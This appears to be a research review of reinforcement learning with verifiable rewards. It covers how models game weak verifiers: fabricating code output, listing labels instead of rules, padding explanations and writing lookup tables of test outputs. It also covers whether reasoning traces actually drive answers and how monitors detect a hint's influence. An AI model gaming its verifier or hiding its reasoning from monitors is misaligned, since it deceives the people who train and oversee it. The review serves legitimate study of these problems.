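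Training on new problems prevents memorization, but models can still learn shortcuts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal sums from REASONING GYM, with 64 new sums at every step. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python" as well as correct answers. Accuracy fell to near zero. When asked to compute 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, a model wrote sensible-looking Python code, made up the code's output and answered −33.054 instead of 79.637.

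When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it in front of correct arithmetic. Accuracy rose but levelled off too low, because nearly every response now earned the reward, leaving little to learn from. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the responses in which each word tends to appear. If those responses are usually worse than average, rewarding the word also rewards bad arithmetic.

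### A rule and a list of trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a shortcut in logic puzzles about trains. The model gets a description of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must write a rule that explains the labels. In the simplest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. Here are two possible answers:

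- **Rule:** a train goes east if it has a red car.
- **List:** train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west.

A verifier that checks only whether each train gets the right label accepts both a general rule and a list of the given trains' labels, though the list can't label any other train. Helff and colleagues call this kind of checking extensional verification.

To tell the two apart, they use *isomorphic perturbation testing*. They give the trains and cars new names throughout the problem, leave colours and other features alone, and check the model's original answer against the renamed version. If train 0 becomes t1 and train 1 becomes t2, the results are:

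| Answer | Original problem | Renamed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Accepted | Accepted, because t1 has a red car |
| List | Accepted | Rejected, because there is no train 0 |

An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

The model never sees the renamed problem. If it did, it could write a new list with the new names and pass again. For that reason, giving a model altered problems would miss this shortcut, though it does expose memorized answers. The renaming test also needs only the final answer, so it works when the trace is hidden or leaves out the real reason for the answer.

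Some lists are harder to spot because they look like rules. GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, but it identified each car by name. Renaming catches this too, but it would miss a list that picks out each train by its features, such as "a train goes east if it has a short red car, or two long blue ones, or a green one with three wheels", because the test doesn't rename features. The test could therefore undercount shortcuts.

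### Which models wrote lists

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. These are the results for the models that they classed as trained with RLVR:

| Model | Shortcuts, 500 easier puzzles | Shortcuts, 500 harder puzzles | Hardest 250 puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23% |
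| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The models classed as not trained with RLVR, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR.

That conclusion is stronger than the comparison allows. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained its models, so their classification is an assumption. Only 47% to 61% of the Ministral models' answers were valid logic programs, and an invalid answer can't pass either check. Two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR also produced no shortcuts.

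A count of zero shortcuts is hard to interpret because a model may tend to take them without showing it in a particular test. GPT-5 mini's total was 0 at low effort, a setting that limits how much the model reasons before it answers, but rose to 32 at medium effort and 84 at high. (Some totals in the paper's text, including this 84, differ by one from its table.)

Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5 nano produced about three-quarters of them, but shortcuts are still more common in the harder levels without it. Much of the increase is probably because models fail to find a real rule more often. At high effort, GPT-5 mini wrote a passing list for about 35% of the third-tier puzzles that it failed to solve properly, and for 42% of those in the hardest tier. That share rose much less than the raw count, which went from 23 to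 59.

The same explanation doesn't work for reasoning effort. GPT-5 mini failed to find a rule more often at medium effort than at high effort, but it wrote lists that passed the verifier for only about 10% of its medium-effort failures. More reasoning helped it find real rules, but also made it more likely to get past the verifier when it didn't find one.

### Two runs with different verifiers

Helff and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the verifier matters. They trained two copies of a 7B Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. One verifier checked answers against the original puzzle, and the other checked them against a renamed version.

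With the original names, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. When the renamed puzzle determined the reward, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

This is good evidence that training with a weak verifier can lead a model to write lists, although there was only one run of each kind. Repetition can't explain the difference, because both runs had the same schedule.

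### A leaky test suite that did little harm

A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Most come from ordinary gaps in the verifier's code. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, describes mathematics checkers that accept the first number anywhere in a response and code checkers that run only the tests the model can see. In that study, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut one faulty mathematics checker's false-positive rate on hostile examples from 83% to 23%.

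Models don't always learn to exploit false positives. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a preregistered experiment, with the main predictions and criteria fixed before the data existed. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks. In one version, a program earned the reward if it passed its task's original tests, of which there were about three. In the other, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests.

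The leaky tests raised training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the two versions differed by only 0.20 points. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. About 15% of rewarded programs were false positives, and this share hardly changed during training.

Zhang checked all 2,821 of these false positives and found that 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the larger test set. Still, the model had many chances to learn from incorrect programs. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so false positives received all the positive reinforcement.

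Zhang argues that training selected for errors the model already made rather than teaching it a new way to cheat. Untrained models produced most of the same characteristic wrong outputs. In the task that produced the most definite errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on a single trick.

The result covers only small models, short tasks and 400 training steps, but it shows that a model can receive a lot of undeserved reward without getting noticeably worse at new problems.

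### Why some errors spread and others fade

The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment mostly exploited gaps in the tests for particular tasks, while a list of trains works on every train puzzle. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether this difference matters. They trained a tiny model on the 64 multiplications from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, with a verifier that accepted the correct product and one wrong answer per problem. They kept the number of false positives fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

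Before training, 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted each wrong answer for only one problem, this share fell to 2.5% after training. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% on average, with individual runs ranging from 2% to 56%. With larger training steps, the rate of the shared wrong answer rose by 60 percentage points, while the rate of wrong answers specific to one problem still fell.

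Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts 11 for 3 × 4 but for none of the other 63 problems. Training on those problems penalizes 11, and because all the problems use the same parameters, the penalties also make 11 less likely for 3 × 4. If the verifier accepts 11 for every problem, no penalty makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems that shared an error no longer mattered.

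This is the closest experimental counterpart to the difference between memorization and shortcuts. Training reinforces a shortcut on every problem with the same weakness, but it penalizes an error that works on only one problem whenever that error appears on the others. However, the model had only about 100,000 parameters, and with very large training steps even errors specific to one problem grew. The false positives in Zhang's experiment also didn't fade, so this account doesn't fully explain that experiment.

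Other experiments have found shortcuts that carry over to new problems. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to explain why a computer policy allowed or blocked an action. One faulty verifier checked whether the cited reasons were enough to determine the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. On policies absent from training, the faulty verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with an accurate verifier raised the true score to 0.871.

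A better verifier may reduce the problem without eliminating it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often models exploited a grader's mistakes on held-out medical and science prompts. A stronger grader made fewer mistakes, but models continued to exploit them throughout training. In self-play, the model's own majority vote may replace the verifier, so a wrong answer can also be marked correct if most of the model's attempts agree on it.

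### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when accepted errors take over. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, then

share of correct answers = p × (1 − q)

If the checker goes from accepting 50% of answers to accepting 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 60%, the average reward rises. But the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 35% to 32%.

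Under an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

G stands for correct answers, H for accepted errors and N for rejected answers. Each s is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the log probability of its group fastest.

The second term is never negative and grows with q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. The first term can be negative if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also makes accepted errors less likely. If it is negative enough, errors become a smaller share of accepted answers even though the verifier keeps rewarding them.

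In a simple simulation, the outcome depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. Correctness improved when that share was 10%, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This setup made hacking unusually easy, since the model had first trained on wrong answers that the verifier would accept and could earn the reward by copying the hint.

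The mathematics also shows that the verifier's record alone can't reveal which wrong answers the verifier accepted, because the rewards, and therefore training, would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. Detecting these errors requires further information about correctness. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to adjust training, 95.2% of answers to test prompts were correct.

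### Repetition as a possible cause

None of these experiments varies repetition while holding both the verifier and the amount of training fixed, so repetition is a plausible but untested cause of shortcuts. Shortcuts can arise without repetition, since the models in the "python" experiment collapsed on problems that were always new.

Of the two larger Olmo models, Olmo 3 32B produced no shortcuts and Olmo 3.1 32B produced 13. VentureBeat quotes their developer, Ai2, as saying that it made the newer model by continuing reinforcement learning for 21 days "with extra epochs" over the same dataset. Either the added repetition or the added training could explain the difference.

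AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* describes how Helff's laboratory at TU Darmstadt later trained the 7B model for about one more pass through its original training data. The model's score on the train puzzles rose only from 15.1 to 15.7, but the laboratory does not report how many shortcuts the model took.

Zhang's experiment comes closer to a test. Zhang trained two other small models on the same 250 tasks for 800 steps, twice as long as in the main experiment, and found no growth in the share of groups whose accepted programs were all false positives. For one of the models, though, the runs would probably have missed an increase of about four percentage points. Each task also came up only about three times in 400 steps, and about six times in 800 if the batch size stayed the same, far below the 25 to 100 visits at which accuracy on new problems starts to suffer. These counts are estimated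 from the main experiment, where the 2,821 false positives made up 8.82% of all attempts, which implies about 6,400 attempts per run, or 800 groups of eight.

Repetition may matter less for shortcuts than for memorization. A model can memorize a problem's answer only by attempting that problem, so repeating the problem gives it more chances. But it can find a shortcut on any problem with the same weakness, so a thousand attempts at different problems may be just as likely to lead to the shortcut as a thousand attempts at one.

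A small problem bank could still encourage shortcuts in another way. If Li and colleagues are right, training on problems where the checker rejects a shortcut helps suppress that shortcut on other problems. A small bank may have no problems where a particular shortcut is rejected, and repeating the bank won't add any. To separate this effect from repetition itself, one could train on small and large banks with the same mix of checker weaknesses, for the same number of steps, and count the shortcuts on new problems.

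## Whether the answer depends on the trace

A model doesn't need the reasoning it writes if it recalls the answer, takes a shortcut, or can work out the answer before writing anything. Researchers test whether an answer causally depends on its trace by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tracked two measures during RLVR. *Causal importance* is how much the model's confidence in its answer changes when researchers cut the trace short. *Sufficiency* is whether another model can recover the answer from the trace alone.

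### Computing the two measures

Suppose a trace has T tokens. For each k from 1 to T, the researchers keep only the first k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record p_k, the probability of the answer it originally gave. They compare each p_k with p_T, the probability after the whole trace:

causal importance = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For probabilities a and b with average m, it is

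JS(a, b) = H(m) − (H(a) + H(b)) / 2

H is the same entropy formula that gave the information in a right-or-wrong reward. Here is an invented example for the problem about free seats, with four cuts instead of one per token:

| Trace so far | Probability of answering 145 | Divergence from the full trace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 rows | 0.1 | 0.531 bits |
| 14 rows of 12 make | 0.1 | 0.531 bits |
| 14 rows of 12 make 168 seats. | 0.2 | 0.397 bits |
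| The whole trace | 0.9 | 0 |

The average is about 0.36 bits. If the probability were 0.9 at every cut, the score would be 0, because the model would have been just as sure of its answer from the start. Yu and colleagues don't say which logarithm they use; with natural logarithms, the average would be about 0.25. An older measure, which *LIFT* (2025) credits to Lanham and colleagues, is the drop in log probability at a single cut.

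Yu and colleagues measure sufficiency by deleting the answer wherever it appears word for word in the trace, then asking GPT-4o mini to follow the remaining steps, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. For example, "14 rows of 12 make 168 seats, 23 people sit down" contains enough information to reach 145 without the question, but "I multiply the rows by the seats and subtract the people" doesn't because it has no numbers.

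Sufficiency is weaker than logical support because it compares GPT-4o mini's two answers with each other, not with the correct answer. If the trace wrongly gave 14 rows of 12 as 158 seats, GPT-4o mini could answer 135 both times and the trace would still score 1.

### Forty tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 kinds of task from REASONING GYM, including geometry, matrix operations and small number puzzles. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

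A fall on about half the tasks could include a lot of random variation. A second set of runs, in which the model had to answer directly without writing a trace, provides stronger evidence. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason did 5.3 points worse on average than the one trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, it did 18 points better. Low values on both measures therefore seem to identify tasks on which the model doesn't need the trace.

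*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes a related effect, in which reinforcement learning also makes models more accurate when they answer without thinking first.

Some traces had almost nothing in them. On matrix problems, the model listed the operations it would perform but never wrote out an intermediate matrix. On futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, Llama3.2-3B's whole trace became "reasoning process here", placeholder text from the prompt.

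Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks with smaller gains, sufficiency fell 63% of the time. Across all 40 tasks, accuracy gains correlated with gains in sufficiency (rank correlation 0.57), but their correlation with gains in causal importance was only 0.17, which could be due to chance.

The 50-point line is a rough threshold. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. A likely explanation is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it starts writing. If a task fits within that limit, RLVR can improve the answers without improving the trace. On harder tasks, the model has to store its intermediate results in the text.

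Even a trace that scores well on both measures can contain faulty reasoning. One problem from the MATH run is to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trained model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) and calculated ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. The geometry is wrong, but a reader could still recover the answer from this trace, and the model may well have needed the calculation to reach it.

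### Were the problems repeated?

The training set for each task had 20,000 examples. Training used batches of 128 examples, with eight attempts at each example, so one pass would take about 156 steps. Yu and colleagues don't say whether training reused examples. REASONING GYM can generate as many as needed, so reuse wasn't necessary.

A trace can apparently become unnecessary because the model has practised that kind of problem, even if each problem is new. Repetition of individual problems is probably not the main reason the answers stopped depending on these traces, since even ten passes through 20,000 examples would be well below the level of reuse that starts to hurt accuracy on new problems.

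New problems can still have repeated answers. A four-by-four sudoku has only 288 possible completed grids. If a generator chose among them evenly, each grid would be the answer to about 69 of 20,000 puzzles. A model could learn these answers even if no puzzle appeared twice in training.

Low causal importance after training on a fixed problem bank therefore doesn't show that repetition caused it. In the MATH run, which drew on a fixed collection, causal importance rose. To isolate the effect of repetition, one could train with different reuse factors and measure causal importance on both practised and new problems. If the model had memorized answers, causal importance should fall much further on the practised ones. Yu and colleagues' experiments don't make this comparison.

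### Other ways that traces and answers come apart

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found a similar drift in a model that handles images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a fixed collection of about 47,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, and had another model judge whether the conclusion of each trace matched the final answer. As training went on, accuracy rose, but the conclusion matched the answer less often.

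This only partly tests whether the answer causally depends on the trace. If a trace concludes B and the model answers A, the model didn't take its answer from that conclusion. But if the two match, the model could still have chosen its answer before it wrote the trace. Zhao and colleagues also warn that results varied greatly between runs that differed only in their random seed.

Replacing the trace with an empty phrase gave more direct evidence. Across five models trained with reinforcement learning and five tests, this never lowered accuracy by more than 2.25 points. One model, ViGoRL-Spatial, did better without its trace on all five tests. However, the models became less certain of their answers, so the traces had some effect that accuracy doesn't measure.

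Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, looked at whether correct answers come with valid reasoning. They trained small models from scratch on generated arithmetic word problems, so that a program could check every step of a trace. All the training traces were valid and used at most 15 operations. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. At 23 operations, the share was 31.6%, or 750 of 2,376. In just over half of those invalid traces, the arithmetic and notation were correct but the model had used the wrong quantities for the problem.

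These models learned by copying traces rather than through RLVR, and each training problem was new, so neither outcome rewards nor repetition can explain the invalid traces. The experiment also measures whether a trace logically supports the answer, not whether the answer causally depends on the trace. In a variation, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the words in the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace. The model trained on these traces never wrote a valid one, yet it solved 75% of 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no trace. The traces therefore helped the model solve problems even though a reader couldn't have followed them as arguments.

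When the training traces came from unrelated problems, the model learned to write useless traces before its answers. It still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly, compared with 88% for the model with no trace.

### When the model settles on an answer

A trace can also affect the answer at first and stop affecting it partway through. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after each sentence and recorded how confident the model was in its answer. They left out problems the model could solve without a trace. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on MATH500, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest.

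Scalena and colleagues call that sentence the commitment boundary. Gemma 4, a Google model, typically reached it 13% to 23% of the way through the trace, depending on the test, while gpt-oss-20b reached it at 43% to 68%. The text after that point often included rechecking and expressions of doubt, but the answer rarely changed.

To test whether the later text matters, they altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 problems:

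| Share of numbers altered | Same answer after altering text before the boundary | Same answer after altering text after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because when the researchers altered the earlier text, they also removed everything after the boundary, leaving the model no later calculation to use. The later text also has some effect, since altering half its numbers changed 28% of answers.

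In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the model's internal states instead of cutting the trace. They used a *logit lens*, which converts the state partway through the model's layers into probabilities for the next word. At each step of the trace, they checked whether the correct answer already had a probability above 0.3 and whether it had appeared in the text. The two checks gave the same result on 61.9% of steps across nine models and seven tests.

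Most disagreements (58.0%) were what Li and colleagues call confabulated steps, where the model keeps writing but the probability of the answer hardly moves. Replacing the text of steps that fell only into this category changed accuracy by just 0.2 points. They acknowledge that the name is a little strong, because the logit lens tracks only the answer and could miss other useful computation.

It isn't clear that reasoning training makes this worse. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Agreement was 10.6 points lower in the 32B version, 5.6 points higher in the 14B version and about the same in the 7B version.

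Difficulty may matter more. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answer from a model's internal state very early in the trace on easy questions that mostly require recall. On hard science questions, the models seemed to be working out the answer as they wrote. Backtracking also occurred almost entirely in responses where the model's internal estimate of the answer shifted a lot, so it wasn't just a stylistic habit. Scalena and colleagues, however, found that the choice of model mattered more than difficulty. If difficulty does matter, heavy practice could make a hard problem work like an easy one, because a model that has seen a problem hundreds of times may recall the answer.

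### What truncation tests miss

Causal importance depends on where in the trace the model reaches its answer, so checking the answer afterwards lowers the score. Suppose a trace has three steps, and the probability of the final answer is 0.1, 0.1 and then 0.9. Its causal importance is 0.35. Now suppose the model adds seven steps to check its work, and the probability stays at 0.9 throughout. The answer depends just as much on the original calculation, but the score falls to 0.11, low enough for the trace to count as one the model hardly uses.

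RLVR can produce this pattern. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026), words associated with checking became more common during training, both before and after the correct answer first appeared. A fall in causal importance could therefore just mean that the model has started to double-check. Double-checking probably doesn't explain the results on Yu and colleagues' low-scoring tasks, where the traces were often short and vague. In their smallest model, longer traces tended to have higher causal importance.

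Removing a successful check usually doesn't change the answer, because the check left the answer as it was. The check could still be useful when the reasoning contains an error. To test this, one has to put an error into the earlier reasoning and see whether the model catches it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) draws a similar distinction between testing whether a model needs its trace and testing whether a wrong trace changes what the model writes next.

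Cutting a trace also leaves the question in place, so the model may find the answer another way even if it used the trace the first time. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists this as a limit of early-answering tests, which measure whether the trace was necessary, not whether it influenced the answer. Asking for an immediate answer may also change how the model works. If the prompt contains an answer key, the model can read the answer there after the cut, so *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (2026) proposes hiding the key during the test.

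These tests also work poorly on individual traces. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared several automatic measures, including one that removes steps, with human labels of unfaithful traces. Three of the measures were moderately informative when the model's answer was correct, but none did detectably better than chance when it was wrong.

### Training models to use their traces

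Yu and colleagues found two ways to make the trace matter more. They took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and fine-tuned the model on a few traces from OpenAI's o3-mini before starting RLVR. The traces didn't include the final answers. These are approximate scores at the end of RLVR:

| Traces copied before RLVR | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
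| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the copied traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that Llama learned more from RLVR after copying full traces. A few examples may be enough to get the model writing traces that RLVR can reinforce. But the copied traces also showed the model how to do the tasks, so accuracy could have risen without the model relying more on its trace.

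The other remedy adds a reward bonus for either causal importance or sufficiency. Training with either bonus generally improved both measures, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained.

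Neither bonus requires good reasoning, though. In one task, the model had to find the fewest swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. After training with the sufficiency bonus, it counted ten swaps for each of two possible patterns and concluded the minimum was −1. After training with the causal-importance bonus, it filled its trace with apparently arbitrary numbers and answered 557.

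Rewarding causal importance could also discourage checking, since the three-step trace above scores three times as high without its seven checks. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, report this kind of damage. They found that rewards based on cutting or corrupting a trace can make traces less informative and reduce exploration and self-correction. Their alternative keeps every line of the trace but shuffles the order, then measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle with several rewards and tested it on new puzzles of the same two kinds and of five others:

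| Reward | Accuracy on the two practised kinds | Accuracy on the five other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.0% | 37.0% |
| Correct answer only | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| With causal-importance bonus | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| With sufficiency bonus | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| With shuffling bonus | 34.5% | 46.8% |

The causal-importance bonus did little harm on the kinds of problem the model had practised, but left it worse than an untrained model on the others. The shuffling bonus beat the sufficiency bonus by a margin small enough to be chance with 500 test problems. Shuffling can also miss that an answer depends on the trace, because some calculations work in any order and a line that states the answer still states it after shuffling. The test uses a frozen copy of the model from before training, so it measures whether the order would matter to the original model, which may differ from the trained one.

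Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, change how training updates the model but keep the reward the same. In one of their methods, only the tokens in the trace contribute directly to the update, which makes it harder for training to strengthen a direct route from the question to the answer. They tried it on DAPO-Math-17K, a fixed bank of mathematics problems, and measured how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the model's internal representation of each token. Compared with ordinary training, the method made the answer more sensitive to the trace and less sensitive to the question, with no loss of accuracy.

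Greater reliance on the trace didn't stop models from taking shortcuts. Jia and colleagues trained models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing a visible set of tests. The models learned to write lookup tables of the expected outputs, both with ordinary training and with all four of the researchers' methods.

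## Whether training makes traces more informative to a monitor

A monitor is a person or a second model that reads traces to check on the model that wrote them. The monitor can learn something from a trace even if the model's answer doesn't depend on that trace. For example, if a model writes "I will list the outputs that the tests expect", the monitor can predict that the model will cheat, whether or not the model needed to write that sentence to do so.

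### Planting a hint

A common way to test monitorability is to plant a hint that changes the model's answer and check whether the trace reveals the hint's influence. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another looked like leaked code from the grading program, and a third was a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. A monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judged from each trace whether the hint had influenced the answer.

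In the earlier problem about free seats, suppose the prompt adds that a professor believes the answer is 155, and the model answers 155. If the trace reads "The professor says 155, so I'll go with that", the monitor can tell that the model followed the professor. If the trace instead miscalculates 14 rows of 12 as 178 seats and subtracts 23 to get 155, the monitor can detect only an arithmetic error.

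### Scoring the monitor

The monitor's *true positive rate* is the share of hint-driven answers that it flags. Its *true negative rate* is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. The usual score multiplies the two:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags 80% of hint-driven answers and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags answers by coin toss scores 0.25.

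The model sometimes gives the hinted answer even without the hint, so it isn't clear which answers the hint caused. Suppose the model gives that answer in 60 of 100 attempts with the hint and 20 of 100 without it. The hint then caused at least 40 of the 60, or two-thirds. If the monitor flags 30 of the 60, its observed rate is 0.5. The standard correction divides this rate by two-thirds, which gives 0.75, and caps the result at 1.

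This correction gives the monitor the benefit of the doubt. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, proved that it gives the highest true positive rate consistent with the data, and they also derived the lowest:

lowest rate = (observed rate + share due to the hint − 1) / share due to the hint

The figure of 0.75 assumes that all 30 flagged answers were among the 40 that the hint caused. If the model would have given 20 of the flagged answers anyway, the monitor caught only 10 of the 40, which gives the lowest rate in the example, 0.25.

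### The first few hundred steps

Xiong and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on different sets of problems for 800 steps. The problems covered mathematics, code, science and instruction following, in which a program checks whether a response meets the stated constraints. The reward depended only on the answer and its format, but monitorability usually rose quickly before levelling off or slightly declining:

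| Training problems | Estimated passes through the bank | Change in g-mean², steps 0–300 | Further change, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 5.5 | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 7.5 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Instruction following | 20 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code | 20 | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | 20 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 28 | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The changes are averages over both models on tests of science, code and general knowledge. The early figure is the change from the untrained model to the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, and the later figure is the change from that checkpoint onward. Random variation alone would therefore produce a positive early figure and a later one around zero or below, so the table probably overstates the early rise.

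Xiong and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) for the same early improvement followed by a plateau or decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites the same paper as evidence that models can exploit a faulty reward without saying so in their traces.

### More variety or less repetition

Xiong and colleagues set out to vary the mix of problems, not the reuse factor. But every run in the table had the same number of steps, so the larger banks also came up less often. With 128 problems per step, 800 steps make 102,400 visits. That is about 20 passes through 5,000 mathematics problems but only 5.5 through the mixed bank of 18,600. (If 128 counts attempts rather than problems, no bank came up even twice.)

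By this estimate, the mathematics run had made 7.7 passes by step 300, more than the mixed run made in all 800 steps. The mixed run's larger late gains could therefore come from more variety, less repetition, or both. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because late changes ranged from −0.04 to +0.04 across three banks with the same reuse factor.

Instruction-following problems seemed especially useful. These are the highest scores that each model reached:

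| Training | Qwen3-4B | Distilled 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| The other three kinds | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| All four kinds together | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| The other three kinds, then instruction following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

The last row used 1,200 training steps instead of 800, which may explain some of its lead. Instruction following alone helped the smaller model much less and made it worse at solving problems.

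The difficulty of the problems also affected the score. After 400 training steps on mathematics problems, the smaller model averaged 0.39 when the problems were easy for it, 0.36 when they were mixed and 0.21 when they were hard. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model succeeded too rarely on hard problems for training to settle on consistent ways of reasoning. Raising the limit on response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the model's average score from 0.36 to 0.29, although it solved slightly more problems.

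### Why monitorability can rise without causal reliance

The checkpoints with the highest monitorability tended to produce the most predictable text. On one set of medical questions, the correlation between g-mean² and entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's words are, was about −0.82 for the smaller model. The narrowing that makes traces on practised problems similar may also make them easier to monitor. But this evidence is only correlational, and both measures change during training.

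Xiong and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text. Monitorability was higher when the model attended more to the prompt while writing the trace and the answer, and lower when it attended more to the trace while writing the answer. The hint is in the prompt, so a model that attends more to the prompt may simply be more likely to mention the hint. The researchers warn that this could give a "false sense of monitorability".

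A more direct test gave partly contrary results. Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion of a trace and checked whether the model's answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that followed the altered trace more often tended to have higher monitorability. For the smaller model, the relationship varied from test to test. The traces came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, so the experiment shows whether a model follows a trace it is given but doesn't test whether it needs the trace it would have written itself.

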